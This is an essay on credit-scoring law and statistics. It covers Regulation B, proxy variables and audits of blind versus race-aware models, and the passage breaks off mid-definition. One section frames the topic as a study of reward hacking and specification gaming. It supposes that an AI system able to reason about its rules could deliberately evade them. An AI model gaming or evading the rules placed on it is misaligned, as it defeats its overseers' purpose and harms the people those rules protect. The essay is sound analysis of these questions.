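# Credit underwriting rules as a test of forbidding an optimizer certain means

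## How lenders score applicants and what the law forbids them to use

Credit underwriting is deciding whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and at what price. Most large consumer lenders in the United States rely on a credit score for much of this decision. The score is a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Lenders may predict default as well as they can, but since the 1970s federal law has forbidden them to use race, sex or certain other characteristics to do so. Over the same decades, lenders moved from scorecards that a clerk could add up by hand to machine learning models with hundreds of inputs, and some are now trying out language models. The same restrictions apply to all of these methods. Credit scoring therefore provides a long record of attempts to forbid certain means to a system with one measurable goal.

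### From past loans to a score

A lender builds a scoring model from loans it has already made. For each loan it has the features, meaning the input variables known on the day of the application, such as income, length of credit history or the share of a card limit in use. It also knows the loan's outcome, which it reduces to a yes-or-no default label, commonly whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within the first year or two. Applicants the lender turned down have no outcome, so the sample reflects the lender's earlier decisions as well as its earlier borrowers. Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes, but these estimates remain guesses.

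Training then finds the weights that best fit the outcomes. In the classic method, logistic regression, the estimated probability of default is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where the x's are the features and the b's are the weights. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty over all past loans. The penalty is −ln p for a loan that defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for a loan that the borrower repaid, so a confident wrong forecast costs a great deal and a confident right one almost nothing.

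Early scorecards did much the same in whole numbers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1976), in a circular on the credit rules then in preparation, described a score as the sum of points for key questions, weighted by the lender's past experience with applicants. Today, lenders commonly scale scores so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment. If a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1, then 620 means 60 to 1 and 580 means 15 to 1. Newer models drop the weighted sum. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, add up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of several others.

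Lenders judge a scoring model mainly by its AUC and its calibration. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repays; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted default rates match observed ones. If the model gives a group of applicants a 5 percent risk of default, about 5 percent of them should default.

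A lender uses the estimated probability of default, p, to decide whether to make a loan. Suppose it earns $900 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,100 on one that defaults. Lending is profitable on average when 900(1 − p) exceeds 5,100p, which happens when p is below 900/6,000, or 15 percent. On the scale above, that puts the cutoff at a score of about 552. The lender can also lend to applicants below the cutoff and use their scores to set a higher interest rate.

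### The training algorithm and the lender

Credit scoring involves two optimizers, and a rule that constrains one may not constrain the other. The training algorithm searches for the weights or trees that give the lowest prediction error, using whatever data columns the lender supplies. The lender searches over models. Its staff choose the label, features, method and cutoff, train perhaps dozens of candidates, and keep the one they expect to be most profitable.

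US law openly accepts the lender's objective. The main rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. A federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), now writes the regulation. Under the CFPB's published definitions, an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system must, among other things, have the purpose of evaluating applicants with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, including low bad-debt losses and low operating expenses.

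A ban on an input fully constrains the training algorithm, which cannot give weight to a column missing from its data. A ban on intent can constrain only the lender, since the algorithm has no intentions. By choosing among trained models, the lender can also produce a result that no single training run was designed to produce. For example, a lender might have 40 candidate models with nearly equal AUC that approve women at slightly different rates, and the model with the highest projected profit might approve the fewest. A lender that picks this model has chosen its lower approval rate for women, even though nobody designed the model to have one.

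In practice, a vendor is often involved as well. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. They point out that the fair lending laws cover institutions that furnish credit directly but not, for instance, companies that sell credit scores. Regulation B lets a lender use a system that someone else built but makes the lender responsible for validating it on its own borrowers. The interviews also suggest that a lender is not a single-minded optimizer, since regulated institutions have staff whose job is to stop discrimination. How much those staff achieve often depends on how well they handle competing business incentives inside the firm.

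### The protected attributes

Before 1974, many lenders asked a married woman for her husband's signature, or counted only part of her income because she might have children. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which President Ford signed in October of that year, responded to complaints about these practices. Representative Lindy Boggs added the words "sex or marital status" to the House committee's bill herself and made new photocopies for the other members. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the act covered only those two attributes until 1976, when Congress reenacted it with a longer list.

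The list has not grown since. It includes race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, and age (if the applicant is old enough to sign a contract). It also includes receiving income from a public assistance program and having exercised, in good faith, a right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act, the larger statute that contains ECOA. The last item protects people from retaliation, for example after they dispute a bill. The statute's term for each item is "prohibited basis"; "protected attribute" means the same.

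Regulation B extends the list to the traits of people around the applicant. A lender may not treat someone worse because of a business partner's religion or the race of people who live near the house securing the loan. This matters because modern data makes it easy to look up a neighborhood's racial makeup, which is not strictly a fact about the applicant.

Discrimination on these grounds takes two legal forms. The first, disparate treatment, means basing a decision on a protected attribute, either directly or through a proxy. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about the attribute and that the lender uses in its place. A lender discriminates directly if it requires a higher income from women than from men, and by proxy if it marks down certain postcodes in order to lend to fewer Black applicants.

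Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A minimum loan size could have this effect if it shut out most buyers in minority neighborhoods and served no real business need, regardless of the lender's intent.

Mortgage lenders must also comply with a second statute, the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Its list of forbidden grounds adds disability and familial status but omits age, marital status and public assistance income. The Act has mattered more since July 2026, when the CFPB's removal of the rule against disparate impact from Regulation B took effect, because the Supreme Court has upheld disparate impact claims under the Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's commentary, includes credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some small business lending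 among the types of credit that the Act does not cover. State laws may still cover these.

### How the bans differ

Most of the practical rules for lenders are in two sections of Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* governs what a lender may ask, and its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* governs what the lender may do with the answers. The table sets out the main cases, including two characteristics that Regulation B addresses by name although they are not on the statute's list.

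| Characteristic | May the lender ask? | May a scoring system use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin, sex | No, apart from self-tests and data collection that other rules require or permit | No |
| Marital status | Not for individual unsecured credit, unless state property law makes it relevant | No |
| Age | Yes | Yes, in a statistically sound system that assigns no negative value to age 62 or over |
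| Public assistance as the source of income | Yes | Not as a variable, though the lender may consider the amount and probable continuance of the income |
| Plans or capacity to have children | No | No, and no group statistics about it either |
| Immigration status | Yes | Yes |

The rules on race are among the strictest. A lender may not consider race "in any aspect of a credit transaction" or penalize applicants for declining to state it. Lenders are also generally barred from asking about race, with exceptions that exist mainly so that their conduct can be checked. A lender may collect data on race and sex to test itself, and most mortgage lenders must collect it so that regulators can look for patterns of discrimination. Mortgage lenders therefore often hold data on race that their models must never use.

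Age is the one protected attribute that a scoring system may use as a variable. To use age, the system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, serve the lender's business interests, follow accepted statistical methods, and be revalidated periodically. Even then, it may not assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of an elderly applicant, defined as anyone 62 or older.

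That phrase has an exact meaning. Elderly applicants must receive at least what the lender's own experience warrants, and also at least what the most favored younger group receives:

points for age 62 and over ≥ max(points that experience warrants, highest points for any younger group)

A scorecard might give 10 points to applicants under 30, 18 points to those aged 30 to 45, and 25 points to those aged 46 to 61. If the loan data support only 20 points for applicants aged 62 and over, the lender must still give them 25, and if the data support 30, it must give them 30. The Federal Reserve's 1976 circular gives a similar example, in which applicants aged 55 to 60 get the most points for age and a 65-year-old must get at least as many. The rule allows the lender to give 25-year-olds fewer points because of their age.

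So the age rule lets lenders keep age in the model but limits the direction in which it may affect the score. Regulation B's examples are written for scorecards that assign points. If a scorecard has one row for age, anyone can check compliance by reading that row. A boosted-tree model has no such row, because the effect of age can vary with everything else on the application. To check that model, a lender would have to take a large set of applications, change only the age, and see whether any score fell.

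Even in a points system, the line between scoring age and not scoring it is somewhat arbitrary. Some lenders use separate scorecards for different age groups. If one card covers people in their twenties or younger and another covers everyone else, the system does not count as scoring age, even though it sorts applicants by age first. If the lender places elderly applicants in a narrower age band, the system does count as scoring age, and the limit applies.

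The rules restrict the use of age more tightly for loan officers than for statistical systems. In what Regulation B calls a judgmental system, an officer may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness, case by case. For example, an officer may note that an elderly applicant for a 30-year mortgage with 5 percent down might die before the loan ends, and that the cost of selling the house could then exceed the applicant's equity. The officer may not refuse a loan because the applicant is 60. The drafters apparently worried more about officers' hunches about age than about statistical correlations with it.

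Regulation B bars lenders from using "aggregate statistics relating to the likelihood that any category of persons" will have children or lose income as a result. It forbids this inference even when the statistics are correct and would improve the forecast. The lender must also assess the reliability of part-time earnings, pensions, alimony and public assistance from the applicant's actual circumstances, not from figures about a group. A scoring system cannot easily do this, because it consists of figures about groups. Regulation B lets the lender avoid the problem by scoring total stated income without judging the reliability of any part of it.

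One rule forbids lenders to consider whether an applicant has a telephone listing in her own name, though they may consider whether there is a telephone in her home. In the 1970s a couple's listing was usually in the husband's name, so having a listing was a proxy for sex and marital status, even though it appeared to indicate stability.

Elsewhere the drafters knowingly allowed lenders to use information related to a forbidden trait. A lender may not use national origin but may use immigration status, and refusing someone for not being a US citizen is not automatically national origin discrimination. A lender that may not ask whether an applicant is married may still ask about alimony obligations, even though the answer may reveal marital status. The drafters seem to have considered each piece of information separately and allowed what was clearly useful in collecting the debt. They could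 do this because a person could read through the few dozen items involved.

### Medical information and social networks

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also bars lenders from obtaining or using medical information to decide whether someone qualifies for credit, subject to exceptions that regulators write. Under one exception, a lender may count a hospital debt as it would any other debt of that size, so long as it treats the debt no worse for being medical and ignores the patient's condition. This distinction is workable for a scorecard but much harder to enforce for a model that learns its own use of each input, because the weight on hospital debt doesn't show whether the debt predicts default as money owed or as a sign of illness.

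The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. According to the European Parliament's summary, social networks do not count as an external source for this assessment. A further article, in the copy of the text at LawPlayer, bars lenders from processing any personal data from social networks that credit databases may contain. It applies the same bar to the "special categories" of data in EU privacy law, which include health, ethnic origin and religion. Because the social network rule bans a source rather than an attribute, a lender may learn an applicant's job from a payslip but not from a profile page.

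EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) gives November 20, 2025 as the deadline for writing the directive into national law and November 20, 2026 as the date from which it applies. Many countries missed the deadline. On October 1, 2026, the European Commission called on Cyprus and 15 other member states to finish writing the directive into national law, as Κωστάκη (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency in *Αιτιολογημένη γνώμη κατά Κύπρου και 15 κ-μ για μη κοινοποίηση μεταφοράς οδηγίας*. Spain reached the November date without passing its reform, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). No record exists so far of how the ban on using social network data works against a trained model.

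### Why credit is a test of constraining an optimizer

A lender's objective is measurable because the lender knows within a year or two who defaulted. Anyone with the loan records can then estimate how much a restriction lowers AUC or how many additional bad loans it causes, which is possible in few other fields.

The forbidden inputs also often help lenders predict who will repay. Groups differ in wealth, job security and family support, which lenders observe poorly, so a protected attribute can supply some of the missing information. The rule against scoring elderly applicants down for their age would be pointless if no data ever suggested doing so. A lender that complies with a ban may therefore lose some accuracy, which it may regain by finding a way around the ban. This makes such bans more informative to study than a ban on a useless input, which would be easy to keep.

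Fair lending rules are old, while rules for other uses of machine learning have mostly been in use for only a few years. Black and colleagues call lenders' compliance programs "likely the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness on the ground". Everyone they interviewed at a covered institution described a designated fair lending unit, although the tests these units run vary widely.

The failure to look for is what AI researchers call specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) discuss the closely related idea of reward hacking, in which an agent maximizes a stand-in objective in a way its designers did not intend. They treat racial disparities in automated lending as a repeatedly measured case of the same problem.

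Credit scoring is only a loose match for gaming in the strict sense, which means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A model that predicts default accurately and declines more Black applicants has met its objective. If something went wrong, the objective left out a restriction. A lender would clearly be gaming a rule against using race if it deleted the race column and then selected the features that best reconstruct it.

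A second reason for caution in drawing lessons from credit is that training a scoring model involves no attempt to evade the rules. Training fits a function to old loans, and the procedure contains no representation of the law or of an examiner. It can pick up forbidden information only as a by-product of predicting well. Any deliberate evasion comes from the lender. An AI system that could reason about the rules imposed on it could both pick up forbidden information and evade the rules deliberately, and the credit record offers little direct evidence about such a system.

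### Where a rule can attach

A regulator that wants to forbid a means has to fasten the ban to something that somebody can observe. A loan decision offers six places, roughly in the order in which the lender comes to them:

- The inputs. The rule bars a feature from the model, as Regulation B does with race, and an examiner can check the list of columns. According to a participant in the study by Black and colleagues, lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of variables: red ones may not enter a model, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relation to credit.
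- The information that inputs carry. The rule reaches permitted features that stand in for a protected attribute. Somebody then has to decide how much of a resemblance is too much, since nearly every feature carries a little.
- The effects. The rule compares approval rates or prices between groups, whatever went into the model, and asks the lender to justify a large gap.
- The choice of model. The rule requires the lender to look for another model that serves its purpose about as well with a smaller gap. This is a constraint on the lender's search and not on any one training run.
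- The stated reasons. The rule entitles a rejected applicant to the principal reasons for the decision, which presupposes that the lender can extract true ones from its model.
- Outside checks. Examiners, auditors or plaintiffs get access to the model, the data or the lender's files, and can test whether the lender did what the other rules require.

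## What a model does when a predictive variable is removed

An input ban is easy to check, but it does not change the loan outcomes. If the forbidden attribute helped predict them, training will recover some of its predictive power from any permitted feature correlated with it. Statisticians call this effect, which occurs even if nobody intends it, omitted-variable bias. For a simple model, a few lines of algebra give its exact size.

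### How other features take up the weight

Suppose an applicant's risk of default is

risk = a + βx + γz

where x is a permitted feature and z is a protected attribute, set to 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The number γ is the difference in risk between members and non-members who have the same x. Membership need not cause the difference, which may come from things the lender cannot see, such as family support.

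The lender has to drop z, but x carries some information about it:

z = c + δx + u

Here δ measures how much z varies with x (the covariance of the two divided by the variance of x), and u is the part of z that x cannot predict. Putting the second equation into the first gives

risk = (a + γc) + (β + γδ)x + γu

A regression on x alone therefore gives x a weight of β + γδ, rather than the β it would get in a regression on both variables. The last term, γu, remains as error. The weight shifts only if the attribute predicts default (γ is not zero) and the feature varies with the attribute (δ is not zero). The formula is only approximate for logistic regression, but the same kind of shift occurs.

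Suppose the permitted feature is length of credit history. Every applicant starts with a risk of 0.10, a short history adds 0.02, and membership of the group adds 0.06. Group members make up 60 percent of applicants with short histories and 20 percent of those with long ones, so δ is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. A blind model, meaning one trained and run without the protected attribute, gives a short history a weight of 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.40 = 0.044, more than double the 0.02 that a short history adds by itself. The constant also rises, from 0.10 to 0.112, because one in five applicants with a long history belongs to the group.

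With 1,000 applicants, half of them with short histories, the blind model gives these estimates:

| Applicants | Number | True risk | Blind model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, outside the group | 400 | 10% | 11.2% |
| Long history, in the group | 100 | 16% | 11.2% |
| Short history, outside the group | 200 | 12% | 15.6% |
| Short history, in the group | 300 | 18% | 15.6% |

The estimates are correct on average for each length of history, so a lender that checks calibration only by score would find nothing wrong. But they are too low for group members, whose average risk is 17.5 percent and average estimate is 14.5 percent, and too high for everyone else, whose average risk is 10.7 percent and average estimate is 12.7 percent.

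A lender that approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 15 percent, as in the earlier example, would reject 200 people outside the group whose true risk is only 12 percent, because they share a feature with the group. It would also approve 100 group members whose true risk is 16 percent. Here the ban helps the group as a whole but hurts outsiders who resemble it. If γ were negative, so that members were safer than their other features suggest, the ban would hurt the group.

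A flexible model that can fit any pattern in x arrives at

estimate = a + βx + γ × (probability of belonging to the group, given x)

A model that can't use group membership adds to each applicant's estimate the difference between the groups multiplied by the chance that someone with the applicant's features is a member. If the features reveal little about membership, this chance is about the same for everyone, and membership has little effect on who gets a loan. As the lender adds features, the chance moves toward 0 or 1 for more applicants, and the model's estimates approach those of a model that includes membership. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the same problem in insurance, where machine learning models can in effect rebuild a forbidden attribute from neutral-looking features.

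The shift in the weight can also help test whether a feature is a proxy. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends adding the attribute back to the regression and checking whether the weight on the suspect feature changes. Here it would fall from 0.044 to 0.02.

### Training with the attribute and scoring everyone at its average

The algebra also suggests a remedy, which Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. The lender keeps a contentious feature x, such as a zip code, but removes the weight it has taken over from the attribute z. To do this, the lender trains the model with z included, so that x gets its own weight of β, and then scores every applicant using the population average of z.

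In the example, 400 of the 1,000 applicants are group members, so the average of z is 0.40 and every estimate includes 0.06 × 0.40 = 0.024. Applicants with long histories get an estimate of 12.4 percent, and those with short histories get 14.4 percent. The 2-point difference equals what a short history adds by itself. Two applicants with the same history get the same estimate.

Pope and Sydnor's method maintains accuracy compared with banning the contentious features outright, because the lender can still tell a short credit history from a long one. They tested the method on unemployment data rather than loan data, using the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to identify unemployment claimants who need help finding work.

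The method is less accurate than the ordinary blind model. The next table applies the 15 percent cutoff to the same applicants and assumes, as before, that the lender earns $900 on a repaid loan and loses $5,100 on a default.

| Model | Group members approved, of 400 | Others approved, of 600 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 0 | 600 | $156,000 |
| Blind | 100 | 400 | $114,000 |
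| Trained with the attribute, scored at its average | 400 | 600 | $96,000 |

Approvals differ so much here because these applicants are all close to the cutoff. The ranking by profit holds more generally, because the blind model makes the best possible forecast from x alone, so no other score that uses only x can be expected to earn more. A lender that uses the averaging method gives up some profit, and competition gives it no reason to adopt the method voluntarily.

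Averaging does not calibrate the model within each group either. The averaged model understates the risk of group members by 3.6 points and overstates everyone else's by 2.4, and both errors are slightly larger than the blind model's. It also misstates risk by length of history. For applicants with long histories, it predicts a default rate of 12.4 percent, but the actual rate is 11.2 percent. IZA World of Labor (2021) describes the same trade-off in the profiling of jobseekers, where lowering the risk of discrimination reduces predictive power.

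The lender also needs data on z to train the model. Outside mortgages, US lenders would generally have to infer race and sex. Using them even in training carries legal risk, because an applicant might argue that taking race into account while building a model is racial discrimination. Some scholars agree that it is, but defend it as a form of affirmative action. *Race-Aware Algorithms* objects that these scholars should first question whether designing a model to avoid bias against Black people discriminates against white people at all.

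Averaging has a further weakness when the same feature predicts different levels of risk in different groups. Suppose a short credit history adds 6 points of risk for men and none for women, many of whom paid their bills for years on accounts in a husband's name. If half of the applicants with short histories are women, a blind model adds about 3 points for everyone with a short history, and so does scoring everyone at the average sex. Only a model that uses each applicant's own sex can avoid raising women's risk scores for a feature that doesn't predict their risk.

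In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie proposed a closely related method, which they call "colorblinding" the inputs, for the predictions courts use to decide whom to hold before trial. They argue that excluding race and everything correlated with it is unlikely to work, because nearly every input is correlated with race. Their second method fits the model to white defendants only and applies it to everyone. On New York City data, both methods led to substantially fewer detentions of Black defendants than commonly used algorithms did. We can infer little about loans from the size of that effect, but it shows that the weight a feature gets from its correlation with race can matter in practice.

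### An audit of 79,251 loans

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what the ban does at a working lender. It uses loan records from a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human intervention. The main data cover 79,251 three-year loans that the platform funded in 2019, with every monthly repayment and all the features in the platform's risk model. The platform had estimated each borrower's race from name and address, and gender from first name.

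An auditor who compares default rates could wrongly conclude that the group that defaults more often faced a lower standard. Suppose a lender estimates every risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10 percent. If all the approved men have a risk of 8 percent, while half the approved women have a risk of 8 percent and half a risk of 2 percent, men will default at 8 percent and women at 5 percent under the same standard. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The lender's standard is revealed by how it treats applicants at the margin, but a group's default rate averages over all its approved members, most of whom may be far from the margin.

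Coots and colleagues therefore compared profits across groups, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. A lender that prices each loan for its risk charges riskier borrowers more, and the extra interest should cover the extra defaults. If the lender estimates risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same return. If one group's loans earn more than another's, the first group has paid too much for its risk relative to the second. The researchers measured the return as the annual interest rate at which a group's repayments were worth what the lender had paid out. The test requires only repayment records and estimates of each borrower's group, so a regulator could run it without seeing the lender's model.

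Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. By this measure, the platform gave Black borrowers and men relatively favorable terms for their risk and overcharged women. Black borrowers still paid a higher average annual percentage rate (APR, the yearly cost of a loan) than White borrowers, 20.2 percent compared with 19.4 percent, and they defaulted more often, 13.4 percent compared with 10.7 percent.

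The lender's caution about risk does not seem to explain these gaps. The platform did set higher target returns on riskier loans, but its targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of principal on loans to both, so caution should have made these loans more profitable than others. The gaps also do not seem to depend on which offers borrowers accepted, though those who shop around might take only offers that are priced too low. The same gaps appeared when the researchers estimated what each group's loans would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer.

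That left errors in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt the model from the same features, using gradient-boosted trees. They trained a "blind" version without race and gender and an "aware" version with both. The blind version had an AUC of 0.665 and the aware version 0.667, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. A lender that compared the two by AUC would see no reason to include race or gender.

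The two versions did differ in calibration. The blind version underestimated the risk of Black borrowers by a wide margin and slightly overestimated the risk of women, while the aware version was accurate for every group. AUC can miss this kind of error because it depends only on how the model ranks borrowers, and a modest shift for one tenth of them changes few rankings. The error also shows that race could not be fully inferred from the platform's many features, since otherwise the blind version would have been accurate for Black borrowers too.

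The researchers then estimated what would happen if the platform switched to the aware model, which fair lending law forbids.

| Borrowers | Blind model's estimate of risk | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | About right | About +1 point | Little change |
| Men | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
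| Women | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Little change |

At this lender, the ban on using race and gender hurt women and favored Black borrowers, although Congress meant it to protect both groups. These opposite effects follow from the algebra when γ is positive for one group and negative for the other. Most of the harm to women came from refusals, since the aware model would approve more women with little change in their average price.

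The audit covers one lender and one type of loan, and it relies on the rebuilt model. To check the platform's own model, the audit used the APR as a stand-in for the withheld score. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's model made similar errors. Race and gender were inferred, which blurs the comparison between groups, and the true gaps may be larger than the measured ones. The profit test also doesn't measure fairness in approvals, so a lender that rejected Black applicants at random and priced the rest correctly would pass it.

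The audit also does not establish why Black borrowers defaulted more often than their features predicted. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possibility among many, that some groups have less access to informal help from family and friends when money runs short. If so, a lender that could measure such help might fix the model without using race, but nobody has shown how to collect that information. The researchers cite other studies in which credit scores also underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women with subprime credit, so the pattern is probably not unique to this platform.

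### Mortgages and machine learning

A lender that replaces an older model with machine learning may change how it treats different groups even if the new model learns nothing about race. Suppose default rates are 6 percent for applicants who use little of their card limit, 7 percent for those who use about half, and 17 percent for those close to the limit. If the three classes are equally large, a straight line fitted to these rates gives estimates of 4.5, 10 and 15.5 percent. A tree-based model fits the actual rates, so its estimates are higher for the lowest and highest classes and lower for the middle one. A group with many members close to their limits will pay more under the new model because the model estimates their risk more accurately.

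The new model might also reconstruct race from combinations of features that the older one could not exploit. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate this effect from that of the new model's greater flexibility, using both traditional and machine learning models to predict default in US mortgage data. If reconstructing race explained the unequal effects, giving the older model race as an input should produce much the same changes. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers wrote that the unequal effects were real but came mainly from the greater flexibility of machine learning, and much less from the reconstruction of race. Machine learning did, however, improve disadvantaged groups' chances of getting a mortgage at all.

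Most of the new disparity in these mortgages came from better predictions based on permitted features, so a rule that stopped all reconstruction of race would have left most of it in place. This weakens the common view that a model without access to race mostly infers it from other variables. The balance could differ at a lender with thousands of features per applicant, where the data would reveal more about race.

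### Gender under three kinds of law

Countries differ on whether lenders may collect an applicant's gender and whether they may use it. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulated how these rules affect lending, using a large public data set from a global online lender. According to a summary by FinRegLab, a research organization, the paper compared three regimes. The first lets lenders collect gender and use it in the model, the second lets them collect it but not use it, and the third forbids them to collect it. US mortgage lenders work under something close to the second, and most other US consumer lenders under the third.

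*Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022), a brief on the results, concludes that collecting protected information may both reduce discrimination and raise profit. That fits the audit of the US platform, where the gender-aware model was more accurate about women and would have approved more of them. A lender barred only from using gender in its model can still collect the data, check whether the model overestimates women's risk, and look for permitted features that reduce the error. If collection is banned too, the lender can at best guess gender from first names, as the US platform did.

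The study is a simulation based on one lender's records, so it cannot show how lenders would behave if the law changed. A lender allowed to use gender would do so where that was profitable, which in another market might mean charging women more.

### Gillis's "input fallacy"

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that regulators' scrutiny of inputs suited loan officers and simple scorecards but does not suit machine learning. Once a model has enough features correlated with race, leaving race out no longer ensures that race plays no part in its predictions. She calls the belief that it does an "algorithmic myth of colorblindness". She also argues that excluding an attribute can widen disparities, as it would for the women with short histories in the example above.

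Gillis divides inputs that nobody would think to ban into those that accurately record an unequal world and those that measure a borrower badly. If employers underpay women, a woman's income may be recorded accurately and still carry the effects of discrimination into her credit price. A credit report with a mistake is a bad measurement, and she cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which 21 percent of consumers had a confirmed error in at least one of their three reports. A ban on protected attributes corrects neither problem. More accurate or more varied data can reduce bad measurement, but they will also let lenders predict the effects of an unequal world more accurately.

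To illustrate the argument, Gillis's slides for *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (2023) describe a hypothetical lender that trains a model on 2,000 past customers and then prices loans for 2,000 new ones. The applicants are real, from a detailed file of mortgage applications that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected, but the defaults are simulated. Gillis predicted which applications a lender would refuse and scaled these predictions to match published default statistics, so the simulated defaults inherit any bias in the original refusals. The exercise can show that a blind model can draw on race, but not how much real blind models do so. The audit by Coots and colleagues is better evidence on that point.

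Gillis argues that stricter input rules would not solve the problem. Limiting lenders to a short list of approved features, such as income and payment history, would make predictions much less accurate and would still disadvantage people whose files contain little information on those features. She would have regulators test a model's outputs instead, by comparing the prices it gives to similar borrowers in different groups and examining what it changes from earlier practice. Regulators would then have to decide which borrowers count as similar and how large a difference is acceptable, decisions they don't have to make when they only ban certain inputs.

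### The case for banning inputs

Critics of input bans tend to undervalue their simplicity. A lender can follow such a ban without a statistical theory of fairness, and an examiner can check compliance quickly. The ban also applies in the same way to a small credit union and a large online lender. Tests of outcomes require data on race and sex that many lenders may not collect, and judgments about which differences matter.

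A ban also stops people from using the attribute openly. This mattered most when loan officers decided applications by judgment, before automation removed much of their discretion. In *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, Morse and Pence (2020) find that replacing human judgment with algorithms reduces discrimination that comes from prejudice, although complex and opaque models can make statistical discrimination easier. Lenders could still be tempted to use race deliberately if the law let them, because it would be profitable in some markets.

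Starr (2023) describes an open use of race outside lending. In 2015, the National Football League settled a concussion lawsuit covering more than 20,000 former players. Claimants had to take cognitive tests, and the program compared each player's result with the normal range for players of the same race. Average scores were lower for Black players, so a result that counted as impairment in a white player could count as normal in a Black one. Black players therefore needed more serious impairments to qualify for payments that could exceed a million dollars. The league announced in June 2021 that it would end the practice. Defenders of the practice could have argued, as with a credit model that uses group membership, that the same result means different things in different groups. A ban on using race would have ruled out the practice without any dispute about the statistics.

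The economist Helen Ladd, whom Yang and Dobbie quote, wrote that the law behind these bans requires mortgage lenders to decide "as if they had no information about the applicant's race", whether or not race is a good predictor of risk. In this legal tradition, someone who pays more because of her race is wronged even if the price matches the average risk of people like her. The aware model in the audit would have raised the average APR of Black borrowers by 0.8 points. An economist would see that as correcting a pricing error, but a civil rights lawyer would see it as what Congress forbade in the 1970s. More data cannot settle this disagreement, because both could accept every number in the audit.

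The argument from equal treatment is weaker when permitted features predict the attribute. In the worked example, the blind model charges group members with long histories 1.2 points for the group's higher risk, while a model that used the attribute would charge them 6. The blind model charges everyone with a short history 3.6 points, whether or not they belong to the group. The ban therefore spares members much of the charge, but this protection shrinks as the remaining features predict membership better. A lender can weaken it by buying more data about its applicants, without adding the forbidden attribute.

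## Defining, detecting and reducing proxies

To enforce the ban on proxies, regulators and courts must decide what counts as one. According to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025), US law has no clear test for this. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the definitions in earlier research and concludes that the term has no single clear definition and covers a cluster of related concerns.

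### Four definitions of a proxy

The loosest definition treats any feature that correlates with the attribute as a proxy. ZIP code is then a proxy for race in a segregated city, and length of credit history is a proxy for age, since a 25-year-old can hardly have a 20-year record. Credit scores also qualify, because they differ by race and ethnicity. In a 2007 study of three scoring models, the Federal Reserve found that Black and Hispanic Americans had lower average scores than white and Asian Americans, according to a summary in the Daily Herald newspaper. Income, savings and home ownership also differ between groups, so a lender that dropped every correlated feature would have few left for scoring applicants. Tschantz adds that association can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label features as proxies when they have only weak ties to the attribute.

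A much narrower definition counts a feature only if it predicts default solely because of its association with the attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, attributes this definition to the Federal Reserve. Once the lender knows an applicant's group, such a feature adds nothing:

P(default | feature, group) = P(default | group)

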